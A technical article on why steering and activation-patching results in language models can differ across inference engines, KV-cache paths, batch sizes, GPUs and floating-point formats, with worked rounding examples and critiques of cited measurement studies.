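# Reproducibility of steering and patching results across inference engines, caches and batches

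## What has to stay the same when a steering or patching experiment is repeated

Steering and activation patching both change a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and its prediction, to see how the output changes. Steering adds something to the activations, while patching replaces some of them with activations from another run. Researchers use steering to push a model toward or away from a behaviour, such as refusing requests, and patching to find out which parts of the model a behaviour depends on.

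Repeating a steering or patching experiment takes more than using the same model, prompt and intervention. The software, the hardware, batching the prompt with others, and reusing cached results from earlier steps can also change the result, although ideally they would not. Most published measurements of these effects come from models running without any intervention, so claims about steered and patched runs often have to rely on reasoning about how the computation works.

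### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they do this. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. "The position of the landmark" is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter names a token.

The model maps each token to a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. Each layer has an attention part followed by a small feed-forward network (an MLP), and each part takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, a final matrix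 turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Positions exchange information only through attention. At each position *i*, an attention head multiplies the stream *xᵢ* by three learned matrices to get a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. It then takes the dot product of *qᵢ* with the key at position *i* and at each earlier position, because a causal mask excludes later ones. A softmax turns these dot products into weights. The head averages the values with those weights and adds a projection of the result to the stream at *i*.

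Changing the residual stream at position *i* alters the keys and values that every higher layer computes at that position, and through them can affect every later token. It cannot affect earlier positions in the same pass.

### The KV cache, prefill, decode and batches

A model generates text by predicting one token, appending it to the input and predicting again. Earlier positions never depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software can store these in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

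Generation with a cache has two phases, prefill and decode. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes prefill as a single step in which the model processes all input tokens, fills the cache and produces one output token. In each decode step, the model processes only the newest token and attends to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Without a cache, the model processes the whole sequence at every step. In exact arithmetic, an unmodified model makes the same predictions with or without a cache.

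Inference engines are programs that run a model for many requests at once. vLLM, a popular open-source engine introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), stores the cache in blocks that different requests can share. This allows prefix caching, in which a new request reuses the stored states of an earlier one that began with the same tokens.

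Engines also group requests into batches, and all requests in a batch share a single forward pass (*Simulate Before You Scale*, 2026). Under continuous batching, which *Vesta* (2026) describes as the usual technique, new requests join while others are still generating, so the batch can change from one token to the next. The engine may also split a long prefill into chunks, or evict a request when the cache is full and later recompute or reload its stored states. The experimenter normally has no control over batching, chunking or eviction.

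### Steering

Steering replaces the residual stream *h* at chosen places with

*h′ = h + αv*

where *v* is a fixed vector of the same length and the coefficient *α* sets strength and sign. One way to obtain *v* is to run the model on prompts with and without an instruction and take the difference in activations. The formula leaves out the places, and these belong to the intervention as much as *v* does. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, write the stream as *h* at layer *l* and position *i* and attach a condition that decides when the addition happens. Their software can select by layer, position, token identity or generation stage. In their comparison of steering tools, one called repeng selects by layer only.

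*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reviews many studies that found the success of steering to be highly sensitive to the chosen strength, *α*. Steering more positions than planned plausibly acts somewhat like raising *α*, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding of the review.

### Activation patching and its score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines activation patching by three runs. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The corrupted run processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved clean one. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried information that matters for the answer.

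A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare prompts, experimenters normalise it:

*score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 12 | 4 |
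| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If an irrelevant software change moves the patched difference by 0.1, the score moves by 0.1/8, or about 0.01, which is too small to notice. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.5 on another prompt pair, the same 0.1 moves the score by 0.2, because a smaller denominator magnifies any disturbance to the runs.

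The formula also has variants. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses the absolute value of the denominator and replaces a denominator of zero with 1. With this variant, a patch that exactly restores the clean run scores −1 instead of 1 when the clean difference is lower than the corrupted one. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

A repeated patching experiment has to patch in the same direction as the original, because the two directions test different things whatever software is used. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary for it. For example, if the output requires both components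 A and B, restoring only A in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting only A in a clean run breaks it.

### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose, then, that the model, prompts, vector or patch, direction and score are all fixed. "The same result" can still mean four things.

| Property | What changes between the runs | What should not change |
|---|---|---|
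| Run-to-run determinism | Nothing: identical inputs, identical configuration | Every bit of the output |
| Batch invariance | How many other requests or tokens share the forward pass | The result for this request |
| Agreement between cache paths | How the keys and values came about: one prefill, token by token, reuse, or recomputation at every step | The result for the same tokens |
| Agreement between engines | The software that executes the model | The result for the same weights and tokens |

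People often check only run-to-run determinism, but a program can pass that check and still give different results when the batch size, cache use or engine changes. Computers round after each addition, so adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, while adding them from right to left gives 0.1. Suppose a program adds from left to right for a single request and from right to left for a batch of eight. It is deterministic, since each batch size always gives the same answer, but it is not batch invariant. If the order depended instead on whether a cache is in use, or on which of two engines is running, the result would change with the cache or the engine.

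Changing the batch size can change a result even when repeated runs are identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. He then multiplied one row of a large matrix on its own and again together with the other 2,047 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, and rerunning the script gives the same gap. The gap is so large because the inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so each output summed 4,096 products of up to a million, many of which cancelled. The example therefore shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of its usual size. On a shared server, other people's traffic sets the batch size, so a deterministic program looks random to each user.

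In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with the cache on and off in three open models, using FP16 (a 16-bit number format) on the same hardware and at the same batch size. They report that repeated runs with the same cache setting gave the same output, but that the two settings produced different token sequences in every case, even when the model always picked the most probable token.

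Switching engines changes more of the computation at once. He's post warns that the matrix script may return a different value on another GPU or with another version of PyTorch, the software library it uses. The post also covers reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains on it, using what should be the same model. In one training run, the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities (a measure of how much two distributions differ) was around 0.001, with occasional spikes. After Thinking Machines made the programs agree bit for bit, the divergence stayed at 0. Batch invariance alone would not have achieved this, because two engines can each add numbers in a fixed order but use different orders.

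None of these measurements involved a steering vector, so they don't show how much the effects change a steering result. But a steered pass consists of the same operations plus one addition, and there is no obvious reason the effects would not apply to it.

### Rounding differences and misapplied interventions

All four properties concern differences caused by rounding. An intervention can also differ between two runs because it was applied to different tokens.

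Suppose a prompt has six tokens, and a hook (code that changes activations during the forward pass) adds *αv* at the last position each pass processes. With a cache, prefill steers token 6, and the next three passes steer tokens 7, 8 and 9. The cache keeps the altered keys and values, so four steered positions influence the prediction in the fourth pass. Without a cache, the fourth pass recomputes all nine tokens, and the hook steers only token 9.

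The two runs use the same hook, vector and coefficient but perform different computations. Using a cache is equivalent to recomputing only if recomputing an old position would give the same keys and values as before, and with this hook it would not.

In principle, exact arithmetic would distinguish the two causes. If the runs would agree in exact arithmetic, their difference comes from rounding, and more precise numbers should shrink it. Chodavarapu and Xu found that the changed tokens in their unsteered models disappeared with 32-bit numbers. If the runs would still disagree, one of them contains a misapplied intervention, which no number format will fix. In the six-token example, the comparison would still be wrong in 64-bit arithmetic.

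Repeating the run does not show whether a difference comes from rounding error or a misapplied intervention, since a misapplied intervention can give bit-identical results every time. The size of the difference in the generated text does not show this either. A rounding error can tip a close choice between two tokens, and the model then continues from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains and affect accuracy. But a misapplied vector with a small coefficient may leave the text unchanged.

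### A typical confounded comparison

The two causes often occur together, usually because it is convenient. Suppose a team wants to know whether a steering vector improves accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The unsteered baseline is an ordinary generation job, so the team runs it in vLLM with caching on. The steered arm needs access to activations, which the standard vLLM package does not provide. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains this limitation and presents a plug-in that adds the access, and Xu and colleagues built EasySteer on vLLM for the same purpose. But PyTorch's own hooks run only in eager mode, where the library executes operations one at a time, while fast engines tend to replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations. So the team runs the steered arm with hooks in a slower research library and turns the cache off to keep token positions simple.

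Software accounts for most of the speed gap between the steered arm and the baseline. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that a steering vector adds only about 0.0002% to the arithmetic of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. In Xu and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and long outputs, unsteered vLLM produced 7,562 tokens per second, while repeng, which runs on the Transformers library, produced 317. At those speeds, running the baseline on repeng as well would take roughly 24 times as long, so people understandably skip it. The two systems also batched differently, with repeng using a fixed batch size of 64 and vLLM using continuous batching.

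Write *Y*(steered, slow) for the accuracy of the steered arm on the slow system, and so on. What the team measures is

*Y*(steered, slow) − *Y*(unsteered, fast) = [*Y*(steered, slow) − *Y*(unsteered, slow)] + [*Y*(unsteered, slow) − *Y*(unsteered, fast)]

The second bracket contains no steering. In an invented example, the unsteered model scores 62% on the fast engine and the steered model scores 66% on the slow one, so the team reports a gain of four points. If the unsteered model would have scored 65% on the slow engine, three of those points come from the change of engine. Testing on more problems would not necessarily remove this error. In Chodavarapu and Xu's tests, cached runs were more accurate in 8 of 9 conditions, which suggests a consistent bias toward higher accuracy with caching. However, they capped answers at 128 new tokens, and they treat the accuracy gap as a sign of bias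 between the cached and uncached paths, not as a measure of reasoning ability.

Adding the missing run, unsteered on the slow system, removes the second bracket. It can't be used to check whether the hook reached the intended tokens, because an unsteered run adds no vector. If the team later moves the steered run to vLLM and the gain shrinks, the cause could be rounding or the six-token problem above.

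A patching score can be wrong if the runs it compares use different configurations. For example, an experimenter might take the clean and corrupted logits from a large batched job but compute the patched runs one at a time with hooks. The numerator of the score then subtracts a corrupted run in one configuration from a patched run in another, so a patch that does nothing can get a nonzero score.

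## Why batch size and kernel choice change a model's numbers

In bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format in which many engines run language models, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and BF16 can hold 256 + 2 exactly.

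Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning the result depends on how the terms are grouped. More digits reduce the problem but do not remove it. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits and still rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example with smaller numbers in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In BF16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, the two orders give identical bits.

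A language model computes most of its numbers by adding many terms, often thousands, so adding them in a different order can change its activations.

### Where a GPU rounds

Kernels, the small programs that run a model's operations on a GPU, generally avoid adding long sums in BF16. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, worked out where NVIDIA GPUs round, to reproduce a model's intermediate values bit for bit on an ordinary processor. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU reads BF16 inputs, keeps the running total in FP32, and rounds to BF16 when it writes the finished result to memory. The normalisation step also computes in FP32, then rounds before multiplying by the learned weights.

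So a matrix multiplication computes 256 + 1 + 1 correctly. But the FP32 total still has rounding errors, and converting it to BF16 can enlarge them. Suppose one order of addition gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003. In BF16, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258, so a gap of 0.00006 grows to 2. Many other small differences disappear in this conversion because both totals round to the same number.

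The number of differences that remain in the output varies a lot. Cankaya compared two NVIDIA matrix libraries, CUTLASS and cuBLAS, on an L40 GPU. With a 256-token input, they disagreed on 37% of the BF16 outputs of one multiplication, typically by one or two of the smallest steps the format allows. With 8,000 tokens, they agreed on every output of the same multiplication.

Rounding also affects the intervention. If an engine stores the residual stream in BF16, a hook that adds 0.9 to a component of 256 leaves it at 256. Adding 0.9 twice has the same result, but adding 1.8 once gives 258. A hook that computes *αv* and then adds it to *h* rounds twice, but a compiler may fuse the multiplication and addition into one instruction that rounds once, which can change the result. Cankaya found this kind of fusion inside an attention kernel, but its application to steering hooks is an inference from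 the arithmetic.

GPU types differ in their hardware arithmetic, which software cannot control. Tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic, add several products at a time. On an A100, the hardware lines up eight products with the running total, cuts off the bits that fall outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains. Other GPU generations use different internal arithmetic. NVIDIA does not officially document it, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

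Cooper and colleagues also warn that a program set to FP32 may not be using it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can run FP32 matrix multiplications in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to a 10-bit significand. PyTorch has a setting to turn this off, but it does not affect kernels written in Triton, a separate language. An experimenter who repeats a run in FP32 to see whether a difference shrinks should check for TF32 first, because it may leave in much of the rounding the test is meant to remove.

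### How batch size changes the order of addition

An H100 GPU has 132 active processing units, or cores, and a kernel is fastest when all of them are busy. The simplest way to divide the work is by row, with one row per token. Rows aren't added to each other, so one core can do a whole sum alone, always in the same order. When there are too few rows to keep every core busy, a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums, which changes how the numbers are grouped when they are added.

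Cankaya points out that the number of matrix rows is the batch size multiplied by the sequence length in prefill, and the number of requests in decode. Going from one request to eight in decode therefore increases the rows from one to eight.

Horace He's post for Thinking Machines examines this in the three kinds of transformer operation that contain sums. One is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and so has to sum their squares. With 200 rows, each core can handle whole rows, but with four, a kernel may split each row among several cores, which can change the result. If the terms are 256, 1, 1 and 1 and, for simplicity, the cores add in BF16, one core working from left to right gets 256. Two cores with two terms each get 256 and 2, for a total of 258. The exact sum is 259, which rounds to 260 in BF16.

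Matrix multiplication needs more work per core, because tensor cores process whole tiles of numbers. In an example from He's post, a kernel divides an output of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns into tiles of 128 by 128. That makes 64 tiles, enough for fewer than half the cores of an H100. A technique called split-K uses more cores by dividing the sum for each output value among several of them. For small batches, the software may also choose a smaller tensor-core instruction, which adds numbers in a different order, or not use tensor cores at all. Another technique, stream-K, splits the sums differently for different tiles, so even a request's position within the batch can affect its result.

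Attention also sums over positions. During decode, each request has only one query, so unless the batch is large, a kernel has to split the sequence to keep the cores busy. It might divide 1,000 stored positions into four groups of 250. In a larger batch, the other requests occupy more cores, so the kernel may use fewer groups.

Changing the groups affects rounding in multiplications as well as sums. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, processes positions in blocks and keeps a running maximum, a running sum of exponentials and a running output. Whenever a new block contains a higher maximum, the kernel multiplies the earlier totals by a correction factor, which adds another rounding step. Some kernels also process cached and new positions separately, so how a cache was built can affect the results.

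Operations that treat each number separately, such as adding a steering vector, have no sum to reorder. The addition should therefore not depend on batch size, although the activation the vector is added to may.

### Which batch sizes agree

Some changes in batch size leave the result unchanged, because libraries often use the same kernel for several sizes. Cankaya ran models in vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, keeping the first request fixed and varying the number of other requests in the batch. Adding requests generally changed the first request's output, but some adjacent batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results in decode. The groups of equivalent sizes were the same for different prompts of the same length, and they became rarer as sequences grew longer.

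Prefill showed the opposite trend. Differences between batch sizes disappeared as prompts grew longer, and above about 4,000 tokens batch size had no effect, apparently because the library was using a single kernel. But activation patching often uses prompts of about a dozen tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and Cankaya found that batch size does matter at that length.

An experimenter can also change the batch size without meaning to. With 100 prompts and a batch size of 32, the last batch contains only four prompts. If a prompt's clean run is in a full batch and its patched run is in the short one, the two runs may use different kernels.

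In all of Cankaya's experiments, the number of neighbouring requests affected the first request, but the tokens in them never did. If this holds with interventions, steering one request should not change the arithmetic of another in the same batch, as long as the hook keeps the requests separate. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks (experts), could be an exception, because the neighbours' tokens determine how many rows each expert processes.

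It's hard to predict which batch sizes will give the same numbers. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS assigns kernels to matrix shapes and had to catalogue the choices. Some other software times several candidate kernels on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine matrix shapes on three types of GPU, and it selected the same settings on all three types for only three of the shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the selection changed for one of the nine shapes because candidates of nearly equal speed swapped places. If software repeats the search at startup, restarting it could therefore be enough to change the order of addition.

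### Several GPUs and mixture-of-experts models

Large models often run on more than one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of a layer's matrices, and for some multiplications the GPUs must add their partial sums together. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the terms are grouped, which can change the sum. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU whole layers and passes only activations between GPUs, so no sum changes. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical outputs.

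In mixture-of-experts models, a small difference can also become a large one during routing, before the model has chosen any token. A router scores the experts and keeps the top few. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a rounding difference can swap one for the other, sending the token through different weights.

The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt in five batch settings and repeated the sweep five times. Among the dense models, which have no experts, Qwen3-8B produced one distinct completion and Qwen3-14B produced two. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two and gpt-oss-20b produced 3.8 on average. These mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive to batching as the dense ones, but the sweeps don't show that routing was the reason, because the models also differed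 in size and family and Verma did not log which experts they used.

For patching, a change of expert could matter even if the final token stays the same. If the clean run used an expert and the patched run did not, replacing that expert's output has no clear meaning. No study cited here measured how often this happens.

### Why concurrency alone does not explain the differences

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling. They argue that thousands of threads run at once on a GPU and finish in an order that varies from run to run. In his post, He quotes their preprint as an example of this view and argues that it misses the main cause.

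The order in which cores finish can change the result only if the kernel adds their values in that order. This happens with an atomic add, an instruction that lets many cores add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. According to the post, the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. There are often enough rows to keep the cores busy without them, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. That would explain why the repeated matrix multiplication in the post gave identical bits a thousand times despite the concurrency. On a server, the number of requests varies, which changes the choice of kernel.

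The post supports this with a test on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Thinking Machines gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common occurring 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

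With batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The GPU was still running many threads at once, so concurrency by itself can't have caused the variation. Replacing the kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the originals, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of batch size. It also used a single prompt, so the count of 80 distinct completions in 1,000 is weak evidence about other prompts.

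Cankaya's experiments fill the first of these gaps because they kept the original kernels. With the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and tensor parallelism fixed, repeated runs gave identical values without any special settings for determinism. Results from different GPUs of the same model also matched.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave different log-probabilities from run to run with the exllama kernel, whose source code contains atomic adds, but identical results with the marlin kernel. This comparison is good evidence that atomic adds can cause run-to-run differences, and that they were the exception in these engines.

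Still, a recent GPU and a standard library don't guarantee repeatable results. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran looped language models, which apply the same block of layers several times to each token, on an NVIDIA GH200. When they reran a BF16 computation in the same process, the results matched bit for bit at only 30% of token positions. The average KL divergence between the two runs was 0.00016, about two thirds of the divergence they found between BF16 and FP32. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help.

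Lu and colleagues traced the problem to the attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations (version 9.24). After they disabled that kernel, every position matched, even across processes and machines, and decoding was no slower. They limit the finding to the GH200 systems they tested. The finding contradicts the claim in He's post that all kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic. It may also contradict Cankaya's conclusion, depending on whether the cuDNN kernel uses atomic adds, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

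With cuDNN attention disabled, Lu and colleagues examined the effect of shape separately by comparing decoding one token at a time with checking several tokens in one pass. The two procedures are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 they generated the same sequence in only 20 of 32 cases. In a separate test on another looped model, the two procedures failed a numerical comparison in all 16 BF16 cases and passed it in all 16 when run in FP32 with TF32 disabled. This suggests that the failures came from rounding rather than an error in the code.

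### How far scores and texts move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models in vLLM under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Decoding always selected the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

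| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | MATH500, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

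The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. Many steering papers report gains of a few points on small test sets, so the AIME'24 figures may be a better guide for them than the MATH500 figures, although none of these models were steered.

Answer lengths varied much more. In BF16, the standard deviation of answer length on a single AIME'24 problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens for the two DeepSeek reasoning models. It averaged 211 and 119 tokens for the other two models, though their answers were limited to 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768.

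FP32 nearly removed the variation, which supports rounding as the cause. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16 and usually showed less variation. Because GPU type, GPU count and batch size varied together, the standard deviations do not show how much each contributed.

Cankaya ranks the sources by how far they move a model's internal values and log-probabilities. Number format and quantization (compressing the weights) have the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and the GPU model. Batch size and tensor parallelism have smaller effects. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100, but hidden states from versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1–5% of their length. A steering vector 5% as long as the residual stream would be no larger than the biggest of these differences. However, the experimenter chooses the vector's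 direction, and there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would point the same way.

The choice of attention kernel also changes the text a model generates. Verma ran 256 mathematics problems through Qwen3-8B. Switching the attention software from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, with nothing else changed, altered 55.1% of the answers, while repeated runs with the same software altered only 0.86%. Accuracy was 90.2% with one and 92.6% with the other, but 256 problems are too few to show that either is better. The same switch changed the text that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B generated on 39.1% and 43.0% of the problems, respectively.

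Adding a hook may also force a change of kernel, because PyTorch's hooks require eager mode. If the engine then runs different or less fused kernels, the model's numbers can change even when the hook adds a zero vector.

A difference in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama-3.2's prompt template inserts the current date. When their runs spanned two days, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs. The differences disappeared when they used the same date for every run.

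### How a tiny difference becomes different text

Most rounding differences don't change the generated text, because the most probable token is well ahead of the next one. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 runs on the same question at the token where their outputs first differ. In one run, the model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In the other, it assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know", so it chose "have" instead.

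A change of three percentage points is about what a single rounding step can produce. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap between "know" and "have" went from 0.125 to almost exactly 0. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Lowering only the logit of "know" by 0.125 reproduces the five probabilities that Yuan and colleagues list for the second run to within 0.02 percentage points. One rounding step in that logit would therefore be enough to explain the change, though other combinations of errors could give the same figures.

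BF16 rounding limits how finely a patching experiment can measure. If a model's final matrix multiplication outputs logits in BF16, logits between 16 and 32 can only change in steps of 0.125, and converting them to FP32 afterwards does not restore the lost precision. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.5 in logits, one step changes the patching score by 0.25.

Longer outputs have more chances for the top two tokens to swap ranks. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, 37% of 1,000-token answers would stay the same, but only about one in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would. Real near-ties are less evenly spread. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models, which also produce the longest answers.

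A single changed completion is weak evidence of how often completions change. In Verma's initial sweep, Qwen3-8B's completion in a batch of eight differed from the single-request completion starting at token 58, while the completions in batches of 32 and 128 matched it. In five later repeats of the sweep, all completions were the same.

Activation patching usually computes its score from one forward pass, so a rounding difference changes the score directly but can't compound over generated tokens. Steering experiments that judge generated text are more sensitive to rounding. As the coefficient *α* increases, the steered model's most likely first word may change from "Sorry" to "Sure", and at some value in between the two are equally likely. Near that value, a change in batch size could determine whether the model appears to refuse. This is an inference from how near-ties work, and the studies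 above did not test it on steered models.

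## How the way a cache was built changes the output

An engine can build the KV cache for a text in one prefill pass, build it token by token, or reuse entries from an earlier request. It can also work without a cache and recompute every position at every step. In exact arithmetic, all four methods lead to the same continuation. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues this for reused prefixes, but adds that floating-point rounding slightly changes the logits in practice.

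These small differences arise partly because the paths give the GPU matrices of different shapes. Prefilling 1,000 tokens computes their keys at each layer in one multiplication with 1,000 rows, while decoding them for a single request takes 1,000 multiplications with one row each. As with batch size, a change of shape can change which kernel runs.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". A rounding difference in one stored key can therefore affect the prediction of every later token.

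Several studies from 2026 measured how much the cache path matters, mainly in models without steering or patching.

### Generation with and without a cache

The largest reported effect comes from Chodavarapu and Xu, who compared generation with the cache on and off. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B on 700 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using three decoding methods and five random seeds. They wrote their own generation loop to record the full probability distribution at every step. In all 31,500 pairs of runs, the cached and uncached texts differed within 128 tokens.

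A control experiment then repeated the comparison in FP16 and FP32 on 600 problems per model, with only 32 steps. The table shows this control next to the main runs with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token).

| Model | Main runs, FP16: mean KL | Control, FP16: mean KL | Control, FP16: flip rate | Control, FP32: mean KL | Control, FP32: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 1.15% | 0.000000028 | 0 |
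| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 11.46 | 0.122 | 1.14% | 0.000000025 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 1.03% | 0.000000028 | 0 |

Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that FP16 rounding is the only cause of the divergence. The differences in the control disappeared in FP32, which supports this conclusion for the control. But the control does not explain the main runs, where the KL divergence was about 100 times as large as in the control with the same models, number format and kind of problem.

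The longer outputs in the main runs don't explain the gap. The median position of the first differing token in those runs was 0, so at least half of the pairs differed at the first position compared. Those differences would have appeared in a 32-step control.

A KL divergence above 10 is also far too large for a rounding difference. If the cached run were certain of the next token and the uncached run gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary, the KL divergence would be about 10.4 with natural logarithms. An average above that level means the two runs were often confident about different tokens. By comparison, Lu and colleagues found an average of 0.00016 between two BF16 runs of the same computation.

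Two runs that are reading different texts would produce values like these. Once the texts differ, the KL at step 50 compares next-word predictions for two different sentences, so its size is little help in finding what made the texts differ. The control fits this explanation too. If 1.15% of the compared steps came after such a split and had a KL of 10.7, and the other steps had almost none, the average would be 0.12, close to the 0.113 measured for LLaMA-2.

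The hidden states support the same conclusion. Chodavarapu and Xu compared the two runs' hidden states at decode step 1 for a subset of strongly diverging examples. At layer 0, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.49 in LLaMA-2 and 0.015 in Mistral. Rounding in a single layer is unlikely to change a vector's direction that much, but feeding the model a different token could.

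Chodavarapu and Xu attribute the sharp growth of the difference in the next layer partly to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one set of keys and values. But the difference grew more in LLaMA-2, which does not use grouped-query attention, than in Mistral (105-fold against 35-fold), and it did not jump in Gemma, which does use it.

So the main figure most likely compares texts that had already diverged. It is unclear why they diverged so early, since the two paths had identical states after prefill and FP16 rarely changed a token in the control. The two loops in the main runs may have given the model different tokens or positions. Teacher forcing (running both paths on the same fixed text) would distinguish this explanation from rounding.

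Until someone runs that test, 100% is a poor estimate of how often using a cache changes a text. The reported KL reduction of more than eight orders of magnitude in FP32 has a related problem, because it compares the KL of the main runs with the FP32 value from the control. Within the control, FP32 still reduced the KL by a factor of four to five million.

### What patching the current position can change

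Chodavarapu and Xu also used activation patching to locate the difference. For the 600 problems per model with the highest KL, they inserted hidden states from the cached run into the uncached run at the first decode step. They patched one layer at a time, then all layers together, and measured the percentage of the KL that the patch removed over 32 steps.

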